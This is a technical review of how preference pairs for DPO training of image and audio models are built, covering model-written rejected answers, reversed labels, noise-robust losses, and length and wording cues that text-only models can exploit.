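Zhang, Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison for image captions. GPT-4 wrote one set of rejected captions by making small changes to correct ones. For the other set, the model being trained listed five probable captions, and the researchers randomly picked one that was not identical to the correct caption. Ordinary DPO scored 137.2 on CIDEr with GPT-4's captions and 135.5 with the model's own, compared with 136.8 before DPO. A caption can differ from the reference and still be true, so the model's own captions may have done worse because many were right, not because they were likely.

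### Data close to the model's own output

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed case for using text that the model is already likely to write, which they call on-policy data. They retested published image models and found that POVID reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object only from 55.7% to 50.7%. RLAIF-V, in which the model writes both answers and a stronger model compares them, reduced it to 16.0%. POVID's chosen answers came from the model's own fine-tuning data, so only its rejected answers were unfamiliar to the model, which fits their argument. But the two methods also differ in their questions, judges and number of training rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of likelihood.

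Their formal argument is mostly about chosen answers. The objective behind DPO penalizes divergence from the reference model, and the penalty becomes infinite if the new model gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. They conclude that DPO can't teach a model to write such an answer. Language models give every text some probability, so this case never occurs exactly, but a very unlikely chosen answer can still be hard to learn. Its log-ratio can rise enough to shrink DPO's weight on the pair while the answer remains too improbable for the model to ever write.

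OPA-DPO makes the chosen answers more likely under the model before applying DPO. The model describes an image, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. OPA-DPO then fine-tunes the model on the corrected descriptions and on reference answers from an existing dataset. In the DPO step, both serve as chosen answers, and the model's original description is the rejected one. Extra terms in the loss compare intact with damaged images and discourage the chosen answers from becoming less likely. The table shows the percentage of responses with hallucinations on two tests, after training on 4,800 examples.

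| Model and test | Before | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, AMBER | 34.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 11.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, Object HalBench | 55.7 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, AMBER | 31.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 12.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, Object HalBench | 51.0 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 16.3 |

The combination worked far better than either stage alone. Part of the reduction came from mentioning fewer objects overall, since the 7-billion-parameter model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, 47.9% instead of 51.6%. More importantly for prompted negatives, the rejected answers were the model's own with and without the SFT stage. The experiment therefore shows that preparing the model for the chosen answers helps, but it doesn't test rejected answers from another source. Kim and colleagues' pipeline already includes a version of this step, fine-tuning on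 their correct traces before DPO.

### Whether chosen or rejected answers matter more

If DPO learns mainly from chosen answers, the source of the rejected ones matters less. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that it does. They show that when chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the DPO loss is lowest for the model

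$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Where chosen answers almost never occur, the ratio is already close to zero, so changing the rejected answers there has little effect. The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter text model and 41,633 prompts. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the score is the text model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test.

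| What varied | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Rejected answer, from second best to worst, with the best answer chosen | 33.6 to 36.5 |
| Chosen answer, from second worst to best, with the worst answer rejected | 25.8 to 36.5 |

Improving the chosen answer raised the score by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected one changed it by less than 3. These are averages of three runs, so they are more reliable than most of the multimodal results. But a chat test measures broad quality, whereas a prompted negative for audio usually targets a specific mistake. The theory also assumes that the answers are independent, while VaPR makes each rejected answer by editing the chosen one. The rejected answers clearly contributed in VaPR, since SFT on the chosen answers alone made the models worse.

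Pan and colleagues also show that DPO comes close to SFT when the rejected answers are fresh samples from the current model. The reason is that

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Pushing down random samples of the model's own output therefore has no effect on average, apart from smaller terms that depend on β, so high likelihood alone doesn't make a rejected answer useful. In their experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8. The finding that the pushes cancel doesn't apply to sampled negatives that a developer has kept because they are wrong. Those are no longer a random sample, so pushing them down moves the model away from its errors.

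Adding some rejected answers from the model itself may still help. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data with such answers, the chat score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger change than they got from varying the quality of rejected answers. Going to 20% brought no further gain, and when the chosen answers were poor, the same 10% added only 1.9 points. Developers who rely on prompted negatives could try adding a small share of the model's own recent errors, which would require far fewer of these errors than replacing all the prompted negatives.

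## Whether the rejected answer is wrong, and believably wrong

A preference label is useful only if the rejected answer is worse than the chosen one. A rejected answer that a language model writes on request can have three faults. Suppose the question is again how many times a dog barks, and the chosen answer is "The dog barks twice."

- **The rejected answer is true.** "The dog barks before the door closes" differs from the chosen answer but may be just as accurate, and DPO would make it less likely.
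- **The chosen answer is false.** If the dog barks four times, a pair that prefers "twice" to "three times" ranks one wrong count above another. Adding an SFT loss, as Kim and colleagues do, then trains the model to say "twice" outright.
- **The rejected answer is absurd.** "The dog barks nine thousand times" is safely false, but no model needs training to avoid it.

A pair's labels can also be reversed, so that the rejected answer is true and the chosen one is false. If the dog barks three times but the pair marks "twice" as chosen and "three times" as rejected, DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong count.

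Avoiding absurd answers increases the risk of true ones, because a believable sound is also more likely to be in the clip unnoticed.

### The horse in the beer commercial

In the beer commercial, an advertisement for Bud Light, the tools that Kim and colleagues combined disagree about more than the opening sound.

| Part of the clip | Captioner | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| First second | A V8 engine revving | Event detector: a neigh |
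| After "Do you smell barbecue?" | "Hulk!" | Speech recogniser: "Oh!" |
| From about 6 seconds | "Cooler rocketslide!" | Speech recogniser: "Cool a rocket sleigh." |
| From about 7 seconds | No animal | Event detector: a second neigh |

If the answer in the chosen trace is the engine, the text model could use the detector's time stamps to write a rejected trace in which a high, wavering cry fills most of the first second, so the clip opens with a horse. This trace would meet every requirement of the prompt, but if a horse does neigh there, the rejected answer is correct and the pair's label is reversed.

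The disputed words could cause other faults. The caption discusses the Hulk as a Marvel character, so a harder question might ask which comic-book character a speaker names. If the man only cries "Oh!", the chosen answer is false and the question has no correct answer. For a question about the later line, the chosen answer might be "Cooler rocketslide" and the rejected one "Cool a rocket sleigh". Both are probably wrong, since neither makes much sense.

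The horse may be real. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2004) described a Bud Light advertisement in which a horse passes gas in a woman's face during a date. The clip may come from a different advertisement, but a horse would fit the recogniser's "sleigh" better than an engine would.

However, labels for neighs are not very reliable. The detector's label is also a category in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled video clips. According to Google's *Neigh, whinny* page, only 5 of 10 sampled videos in that category were labelled accurately. Ten videos are too few for a precise rate, and the check covered AudioSet's labels rather than this detector.

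The spectrogram reading is inconclusive because it may be wrong. It puts the strongest energy between 2,500 and 12,500 hertz, which is too high for the deep engine in the caption, but also for the men's voices that fill most of the clip.

The chosen answers in DIFFA-2 can have the same weakness. A text model used descriptions of the clips to write many of the answers in the fine-tuning data, with instructions to imagine that it could hear them. About 11% of the fine-tuning examples come from WavCaps, a caption collection described as "weakly-labelled" in its title. If a description is wrong, the chosen answer may be wrong too, and a rejected answer that contradicts it may be right.

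Editing an answer without seeing the image carries a similar risk. Wadhawan and colleagues print a pair about the weather in which both answers say it is rainy, but the chosen one mentions pouring rain and the rejected one a light drizzle. The rejected answer still gives the right weather. In another pair, the edit changes night with a dark sky to twilight with a darkening sky, a difference that a single photograph may not show.

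### What the human checks covered

The twelve graduate students who compared traces for Kim and colleagues inspected 96 pairs from the final dataset, and two of them rated each pair. Half the pairs contained a short correct trace and its extension, and the other half contained an incorrect trace and its correction. The raters listened to the clip and saw the question with its correct answer marked, but did not see the text description. They skipped the traces if they thought nobody could answer the question from the audio.

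| Judgement | Share of "yes" | Raters agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is answerable | 90% | 85% | 0.22 |
| The incorrect trace is believable | 77% | 66% | 0.07 |
| A short correct trace contains a hallucination | 13% | 79%, all traces | 0.21, all traces |
| An extended trace contains a hallucination | 18–19% | 79%, all traces | 0.21, all traces |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

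The 77% figure comes from raters who judged whether a supposedly incorrect trace reflected a believable confusion, such as mishearing an ambiguous sound, or was random nonsense. They did not judge whether the trace was false, so one that correctly described a horse would probably have counted as believable. The figure rests on about 88 judgements, which gives a sampling error of roughly 9 points either way.

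The raters also agreed on which traces were believable barely more often than they would have by chance. They agreed 66% of the time, while two people who each said "yes" to 77% of the traces at random would agree about 65% of the time ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$). The average may still be informative, but a developer could not rely on a single rater's judgement to remove the bad traces.

The evidence about false chosen answers is indirect, because the raters were not asked whether the marked answer was correct, and a question can be answerable even if its marked answer is wrong. They did flag sounds or attributes with no audible basis in 13% of the short correct traces and 18 to 19% of the extended ones. Both kinds of trace serve as chosen answers in DPO.

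At least one of the two raters flagged a hallucination in 26% of traces, but both did so in only 5%. Kim and colleagues conclude that most flags were borderline, but the raters may instead have missed real errors. If every flag was right and the two raters noticed errors independently, each caught about a third of the traces with hallucinations, and about 48% of all traces would contain one. Those assumptions are extreme, but the 5% figure alone can't rule out a rate much higher than 5%.

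Wadhawan and colleagues checked 500 of their 30,000 image pairs, spread across all ten categories. Three annotators, including co-authors, saw the image, the question and both answers. They decided whether the rejected answer was a hard negative or was similar to the chosen one, ignoring length and wording. They reviewed 250 samples in four hours each day, just under a minute each. The rejected answer met the criteria in 97% of cases.

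This is good evidence that few edits left the meaning unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the edited answers were false, because a true answer with different content fits neither option well. The annotators also knew which answer was supposed to be wrong, and some had helped design the dataset.

The reported Fleiss' kappa of 86% is very high. If 97% of all judgements were positive, a kappa that high would mean that annotators agreed in about 99% of comparisons. If 86% is instead the plain rate of agreement, and 97% is the share of samples that the majority judged positive, then one annotator dissented on about a fifth of the samples.

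These checks are also the most direct evidence from either project on how well models make mistakes on request. GPT-4o's higher score (97%, against 77% for Qwen3-Next-80B) does not show that it is better at this, because changing "four" to "six" is easier than inventing a whole argument, and the image annotators did not judge whether a mistake was believable. A better test would use clips with known contents, such as mixtures of separately recorded sounds, and would not tell listeners which answer was meant to be wrong.

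### How reversed labels limit the margin

Suppose that a share $e$ of the pairs have reversed labels and that the model cannot distinguish them from the others. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the answer that is really better. A correctly labelled pair then has a margin of $m$ and a reversed pair a margin of $-m$, so the average DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -(1-e)\ln\sigma(m) - e\ln\sigma(-m).$$

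Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$. Setting this to zero gives the best margin:

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Reversed pairs | Best margin | Growth in the odds of the better answer (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | About 2.5 million times |
| 10% | 2.20 | About 59,000 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | About 1,000 times |
| 30% | 0.85 | About 69 times |
| 50% | 0 | None |

If all the labels were correct, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, but with 10% reversed, the margin stops growing at about 2.2. There, each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.1, and each reversed pair has a weight of 0.9 because the model ranks it against its label. Correct pairs outnumber reversed ones nine to one, so their opposing effects on the margin cancel out.

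Scattered reversals therefore weaken the preference but don't overturn it. Even with 20% of pairs reversed, the odds can grow a thousandfold, but learning is slower because the average push at the start of training is $1-2e$ times its usual size, here 60%.

Reversed labels are more dangerous when they cluster. If a captioner regularly mistook horses for engines, most pairs about horses could be reversed even if few pairs in the whole dataset were. If 70% of the horse pairs were reversed, the best margin for the true answer would be −0.85, and the model would learn to report engines instead of horses.

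The formula also assumes that the model can't recognise individual pairs. A large model that sees the same pairs several times may memorise their labels, including the wrong ones.

Reversals also limit reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model's implied reward favours the chosen answer. On new pairs of the same kind, a model that has learned the true preference reaches an accuracy of only $1-e$. Accuracy of 100% almost from the start of training suggests the rejected answers are too easy to recognise.

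Wadhawan and colleagues found an accuracy of only about 50% with SIMA, a method in which an image model writes and judges both answers. In a fifth of the pairs, the two answers were identical, so their gradients in DPO cancel exactly. Many others were nearly identical, so their labels gave the model little consistent information.

### Losses that allow for reversed labels

Several variants of DPO include an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label is reversed. Conservative DPO mixes the ordinary loss with the loss for the opposite label:

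$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

This stops the model from becoming too sure of any pair, but it limits the margin even when every label is correct. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives it as an upper bound on another loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label:

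$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Here $m$ is the margin in the labelled direction. On average, neither loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels, as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) points out. Its alternative subtracts the loss for the opposite label, in a formula that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

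To see why this works, let $A$ be the DPO loss for the true order of the two answers and $B$ the loss for the opposite order. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels give the true order and a share $\varepsilon$ the opposite one, so the average is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = A.$$

The table compares the losses when 10% of labels are reversed and the developer has set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. The last column shows how strongly each loss pushes on a pair that the model ranks firmly against its label.

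| Loss | Best margin | Weight at a margin of −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2.20 | 0.98 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| Label probability | No limit | 0.12 |
| Robust DPO | No limit | 1.11 |

The label-probability loss gives such a pair little weight, much like the modified loss that Zhang, Tang and colleagues used for masked images. Robust DPO gives it more weight than ordinary DPO and relies on other pairs to cancel the mistake, which requires many similar pairs. The robust loss on a single pair also falls without limit as the pair's margin grows, which could be a problem if the model memorises its training data.

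All three variants need a value for $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real annotation noise, but that range refers to human annotators. The rate for prompted errors could differ, and neither human check measured it.

A single flip rate also fits prompted errors poorly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate vary from pair to pair. In the beer commercial, a question about the opening sound would need a higher rate than one about the closing words, "It's all here", on which the captioner and the speech recogniser agree. Developers could estimate rates from whether the tools agree, though both tools can make the same mistake.

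These losses all assume that one answer is better and that the label may have swapped the two. If both answers are true or both are false, there may be no correct order to recover, so it is better to remove the pair.

### Automatic filters

The "usable" flag in DIFFA-2 is a weak filter for false chosen answers. Zhou and colleagues tell the model to treat the reference answer as the good one and to write a worse one, then ask it whether the reference answer is better. The instructions for the flag also don't cover absurd rejected answers.

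The text model that Kim and colleagues use to check the harder questions also wrote them, from the same descriptions. Its instructions require it to reject any question that is based on an over-interpretation of the description or leaves several options equally plausible, so it might detect the disagreement about the horse and reject a question about the opening sound. But the original questions do not go through this check, and if all the tools make the same mistake, there is no disagreement for the model to detect.

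A filter that checks answers only against the descriptions can't detect errors in the descriptions themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs for questions with four options. In 50 of them, the description is wrong about the disputed fact and the chosen answer repeats the error. In another 50, the description is right, but the model asked to write a wrong answer writes a correct one. Even a filter that compared answers with descriptions perfectly would remove only the second 50 pairs and keep the first 50, because their chosen answers match the descriptions.

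The 950 remaining pairs would include 50 with a false chosen answer. If the writing model picked the rejected option at random, about 17 of the 50 would have a true rejected answer, which reverses the label, and the other 33 would have two false answers. Repeating the check or using a better text model would not remove these 50 pairs.

A filter needs access to the clip or image to catch these errors. A second audio model could check the clip, although it might get it wrong too. Developers could also keep only rejected answers that contradict every tool's output, but this would discard many of the subtle confusions that make prompted errors useful.

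Human checking is practical for small datasets. At the pace of the VaPR annotators, one person could check all 3,000 DIFFA-2 pairs in about 48 hours, though listening to the audio would add time. The 60,000 pairs that Kim and colleagues used for DPO would take about 960 hours. Checking a few hundred pairs would be enough for a useful estimate of the flip rate, provided the annotators judged whether each answer was true without knowing which one the developers had rejected.

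## Length, wording and other surface differences between the two answers

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a rejected answer that is false and believable if it also differs from the chosen answer in surface cues such as length, wording or style. One way to check for these cues is to have a person or a text-only model guess which answer in each pair was chosen, without the image or sound. If the answers can be told apart only by looking or listening, the guesses will be right about half the time.

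A blind reader can score higher for reasons other than surface cues. It would prefer a white living room to a turquoise one from general knowledge, and would reject the violin trace because its argument is poor. In both cases, though, a model could lower the DPO loss without using the audio or visual input. An ordinary text model can detect odd or ungrammatical sentences, while a model trained on some of the pairs can also learn patterns specific to that dataset. Because DPO also trains on the pairs, the trained reader is the better guide to what a DPO-trained model could exploit.

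### Image tests that needed no image

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that wording alone could often give away the answer in tests that asked image models to choose between a true caption and an altered one. Simple programs had altered the captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, producing sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse." The team had two models choose the caption they rated higher, without the image: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On nine of ten tasks, one of these models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text.

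They then built a new test. ChatGPT altered the captions under instructions to keep them fluent and sensible, people removed any altered caption that was still true, and a program balanced the remaining pairs. For each pair, the program measured how much higher the true caption scored than the altered one on plausibility and on grammar. If the true caption scored 0.2 higher on plausibility and 0.1 higher on grammar in 300 pairs, and lower by the same amounts in 100 pairs, the program would keep all 100 of the second group and a random 100 of the first. On the balanced test, Vera and the grammar checker scored 49 to 50%.

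Balancing removes only the differences those two models detect. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used BLIP, a captioning model, to estimate how probable each caption is when the image gives no information. Picking the more probable caption scored 74.6% on the same test.

Hsieh and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to prefer true captions to altered ones, which resembles training on preference pairs. The table compares this model's accuracy (%) with that of CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning.

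| Alteration used in training | Test made by the same kind of program, ordinary → with altered captions | SugarCrepe, ordinary → with altered captions |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Two words swapped | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |

Training on the two kinds of altered captions raised accuracy by 17 and 26 points on the first test but only about 4 and 5 on SugarCrepe, so most of the apparent gain came from recognising the program's edits. A third alteration inserted "no" or "not", and training on it raised accuracy on captions of the same type from 61.2% to 99.5%. SugarCrepe has no such captions because the inserted word alone is enough to identify the wrong answer.

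### The blind test on preference pairs

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the blind test on three sets of preference pairs for images. They trained reward models, which give each answer a score, once with the images and once without. The test pairs came from the same three sets but used new images.

| Dataset | Source of the preference | Accuracy with images (%) | Accuracy without images (%) |
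|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V judges several answers | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| POVID | GPT-4V inserts mistakes | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| RLHF-V | People correct a model's answer | 87.0 | 85.5 |

POVID is the only one of the three built from prompted negatives, and text-only models picked its chosen answer almost every time. Length explains only part of this. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, so always picking the shorter answer would be right at most about 69% of the time. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. They identify descriptive details that the question didn't call for as one remaining cue, which were often added along with the mistakes. In one example, slight changes to both answers made the reward models prefer the wrong one, with or without the image.

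A reward model trained on POVID with images also did badly on other datasets, scoring 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% on RLHF-V. The model trained on VLFeedback scored 89.5% on POVID and 69.0% on RLHF-V. It did nearly as well after the team cut its training data to 3,000 questions, so POVID's smaller size does not explain the difference.

These are reward models, not models trained with DPO, but reward modelling and DPO both fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same pairs, so DPO could learn the same cues. These cues need not cancel all the benefit of preference training, since POVID reduced invented objects in captions.

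To weaken the cues, Li, Wen and colleagues train a text-only reward model alongside the full one and multiply the full model's loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}.$$

The method gives more weight to pairs on which the text-only model has a high loss. A pair with a full loss of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.04 if its text-only loss is 0.02, and 0.75 if its text-only loss is 1.5. Average accuracy on datasets other than the training one rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on pairs like those in the training dataset fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method needs some pairs with a high text-only loss, and POVID has few.

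No comparable test of prompted audio pairs seems to exist, although it would need only the text of the questions and answers.

### Who wrote each answer

Prompted negatives often have a different author from the chosen answers, as in the audio data of Kim and colleagues. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, avoid rejected answers written by a model for this reason. They show that, under idealised conditions, the best score for an answer is

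$$s^\star(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar q(y \mid x)} + C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the text as a chosen answer, $\bar q$ its probability as a rejected answer, $\beta$ a scaling factor and $C$ a constant. Any feature that is more common on one side changes this ratio, whether or not it has to do with the facts.

Pan and colleagues' result for DPO contains the same ratio, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose the phrase "which suggests" appears in 5% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, and nothing else differs. The odds of the phrase are 1 to 19 among chosen answers and 1 to 4 among rejected ones, a ratio of 0.21. With β at 0.2, the ideal solution multiplies the model's odds of using the phrase by $0.21^5$, making them about 2,400 times smaller. Real training moves the odds in the same direction but stops long before that point.

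Li, Fan and colleagues tested the effect of authorship by training a small scoring layer on top of a frozen image model to rank captions written by people above a model's captions of the same images. On Multimodal RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, the layer scored 36%, which is below chance. When they used it to pick the best of several generated captions, it tended to pick those with more hallucinations.

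A developer can reduce differences in wording by having one model write both answers. VaPR does this for yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4o rewrites both the original answer and the false one. Small differences can still remain. In one printed pair, the chosen answer refers to people "shown in the picture" and the rejected one to people "visible in the image".

### How far the answers differ

For other questions, VaPR relies on small edits. Wadhawan and colleagues measured the size of these edits with the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. Changing "four planes" to "six planes" gives a distance of 1. They compared VaPR with POVID, RLAIF-V, HA-DPO and CSR. HA-DPO relies on a large closed model for its annotations, while in CSR the model being trained writes and scores its own answers.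 The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much longer the chosen answer is on average than the rejected one.

| Dataset | Edit distance, all answers | Edit distance, long answers | Length gap (tokens) | Chosen minus rejected (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 19 | 3 | about +1 |
| POVID | 30 | 53 | 16 | about −3 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 65 | 18 | about −6 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 76 | 15 | about 0 |
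| CSR | 97 | 97 | 27 | about −9 |

CSR contains only long answers (more than 100 tokens), so the column for long answers gives the fairer comparison. VaPR still has by far the smallest edits in that column. RLAIF-V's answers differ in length by 15 tokens on average, but the chosen answer is longer about as often as it is shorter, so a model would gain little by simply preferring longer or shorter answers.

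Wadhawan and colleagues report that the rejected answer is longer in 79% of VaPR pairs and the chosen answer in 21%. The 79% almost certainly includes pairs of equal length. These shares leave no room for ties, yet replacing "four" with "six" normally doesn't change the length. The average gap is also only about one token in the 79%, against 10 in the 21%. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore be right much less than 79% of the time. Greater length may even be the stronger cue for the chosen answer, which is probably the longer one when the lengths differ a lot.

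Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers does not remove length as a cue. If rejected answers are longer for counting questions and shorter for colour questions, a model could learn both habits. Li, Fan and colleagues state formally that length stops being a cue only if the two sides match in length for each kind of content. Their edits preserve length in two-thirds of pairs and shorten the caption by about 5% in the rest. That was enough to leave a length preference in the scoring layer, with opposite signs in the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models.

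### Correcting for length in the loss

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so shifting each one by the same small amount changes the total more for a long answer than for a short one. Several variants of DPO try to correct for this.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO exploited length in summarisation and dialogue. Their remedy charges the reward a small amount $\alpha$ per token, which changes the margin to

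$$m' = m + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. The margin then starts at 1 instead of 0, and the weight on the pair at 0.27 instead of 0.5. Length already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair. With length held constant, this improved win rates by up to 20%.

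A length penalty with a positive coefficient $\alpha$ suits chat data, where judges tend to favour long answers. In POVID, HA-DPO and CSR, the rejected answers are longer on average. The same penalty would give many of those pairs a negative margin at the start of training, which would then push even harder against long answers. A developer would need a negative $\alpha$ for this data.

Other corrections change which tokens count:

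- SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), compares equal numbers of tokens by taking a random sample from the longer answer. If a rejected trace is twice as long as the chosen one and a single word makes it wrong, the sample misses that word half the time.
- LD-DPO, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. It shortened models' outputs by 10 to 40%. But a reasoning trace usually ends with its answer, so a long wrong trace could lose much of the push against its wrong conclusion.
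- Length-instruction fine-tuning, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, adds explicit length limits to the training questions. The model can then learn to follow a stated limit instead of favouring one length everywhere.

None of these methods deals with wording. Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths and their text-only models stayed accurate, so a length correction would have left most of POVID's cues in place. In VaPR, the gaps are so small that there is little to correct.

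### What fast ranking shows

Wadhawan and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on VaPR, POVID and pairs made by the SIMA method, and plotted reward accuracy during training. With POVID it soon reached almost 100%. With VaPR it climbed gradually to about 90%, and with SIMA it stayed near 50%. They suggest that accuracy rose so fast with POVID because the model was learning length and style.

As support, they note that POVID's rejected answers were much less probable under the reference model than VaPR's, while the chosen answers were about equally probable. This gap gives POVID no head start, because every pair begins with a margin of zero. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The margin is then

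$$m = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}),$$

so with β at 0.2, a rise in $\Delta_\theta$ from 20 to 25 produces a margin of 1, and so does a rise from 0 to 5.

The same algebra weakens their explanation for SIMA's low accuracy, which is that a $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ near zero removes the restraint of the reference model. The loss measures movement away from the reference model whatever the value of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. A simpler explanation is that many of SIMA's pairs contain identical or nearly identical answers.

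A model can learn to rank the answers quickly without learning a shortcut. POVID's answers differ by about 30 words and VaPR's by 6, so small changes in probability add up over more words in POVID. The mistakes may also be obvious to anyone who looks at the picture, in which case a model could learn to rank the answers quickly by using the picture.

In experiments by Li, Fan and colleagues, near-perfect ranking of caption pairs did not guarantee better results on outside tests. They trained their scoring layer mostly on captions with one changed fact, such as a red fence changed to blue. It ranked at least 99.5% of such pairs correctly under all 540 combinations of training settings they tried. With equal numbers of pairs, training on these edits led to scores 3 to 5 points higher on outside tests than training on RLAIF-V's pairs. When the rejected captions came from other images, training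 accuracy also reached 99%, but the result on an outside test was worse than with no training.

For POVID, the blind test is much better evidence of shortcuts than the training curve. VaPR's slower curve is also ambiguous. It may be slower because the pairs require closer attention to the image, or because neither answer is better in some pairs, such as the one in which both answers report rain.

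### Cues that survive matching

Even if the two answers match in length and wording, the replacements can follow a pattern. VaPR's penalty list discourages the editor from reusing the same colours and numbers, but it doesn't control the direction of the error. Wadhawan and colleagues print nine edited answers to counting questions. Seven raise the number, as when three motorcycles become six, and two lower it. These examples are not a random sample, but if the whole dataset had the same balance, always choosing the answer with the smaller number would be right 78% of the time.

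This drift is natural, because there are more wrong numbers above a count of two or three than below it. A developer could counter it by matching the numbers across pairs, so that for every pair that prefers "three" to "six", another prefers "six" to "three", and the model has to count to tell which answer is right.

Longer traces have less obvious patterns. A model that must argue for an answer it has been told is wrong may hedge more often or rely on weak reasons, such as claiming that a "subtle" violin melody anchors a dance track. Training against weak reasons is worthwhile even if it teaches nothing about listening, but training against hedging could do harm by making phrases such as "might be" less likely even when a sound is unclear.

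A developer could separate these cues by repeating the blind test with parts of the text removed. If accuracy fell sharply without the hedging words, they were probably the cue. SugarCrepe's balancing method could then remove some of the affected pairs, but it discards most of the data when nearly every pair contains the cue. If a blind model ranks 400 pairs with 99.5% accuracy, it makes only two mistakes, so balancing would leave at most four pairs. Changing the prompt and regenerating the rejected answers would then make more sense.

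### Fewer "yes" answers

The VaPR models shift from "yes" towards "no" on NaturalBench, where "yes" is correct half the time, so favouring either answer is a bias. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the shift to better perception, but it can be hard to tell a better model from one with a different bias.

A change in a model's bias toward answering "yes" or "no" can raise its accuracy without improving its perception. The three invented models below distinguish the two kinds of image equally well and differ only in how strong the evidence must be before they answer "yes".

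| Invented model | Says "yes" when "yes" is right (%) | Says "yes" when "no" is right (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "yes" | 90 | 61 | 64.5 |
| Has no lean | 69 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Leans towards "no" | 39 | 10 | 64.5 |

A model that moved from the first row to somewhere between the second and third would become more accurate and pick up a new bias.

The published scores fit that description, though they don't rule out better perception. All six VaPR models improved on NaturalBench. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA gained the most, from 14.9 to 18.2, and also leaned most towards "no". On POPE, the test of whether an object is present, four models improved, one stayed level and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA fell from 85.9 to 85.4. POPE's F1 score falls when a model misses objects that are there, so too many "no" answers would lower it.

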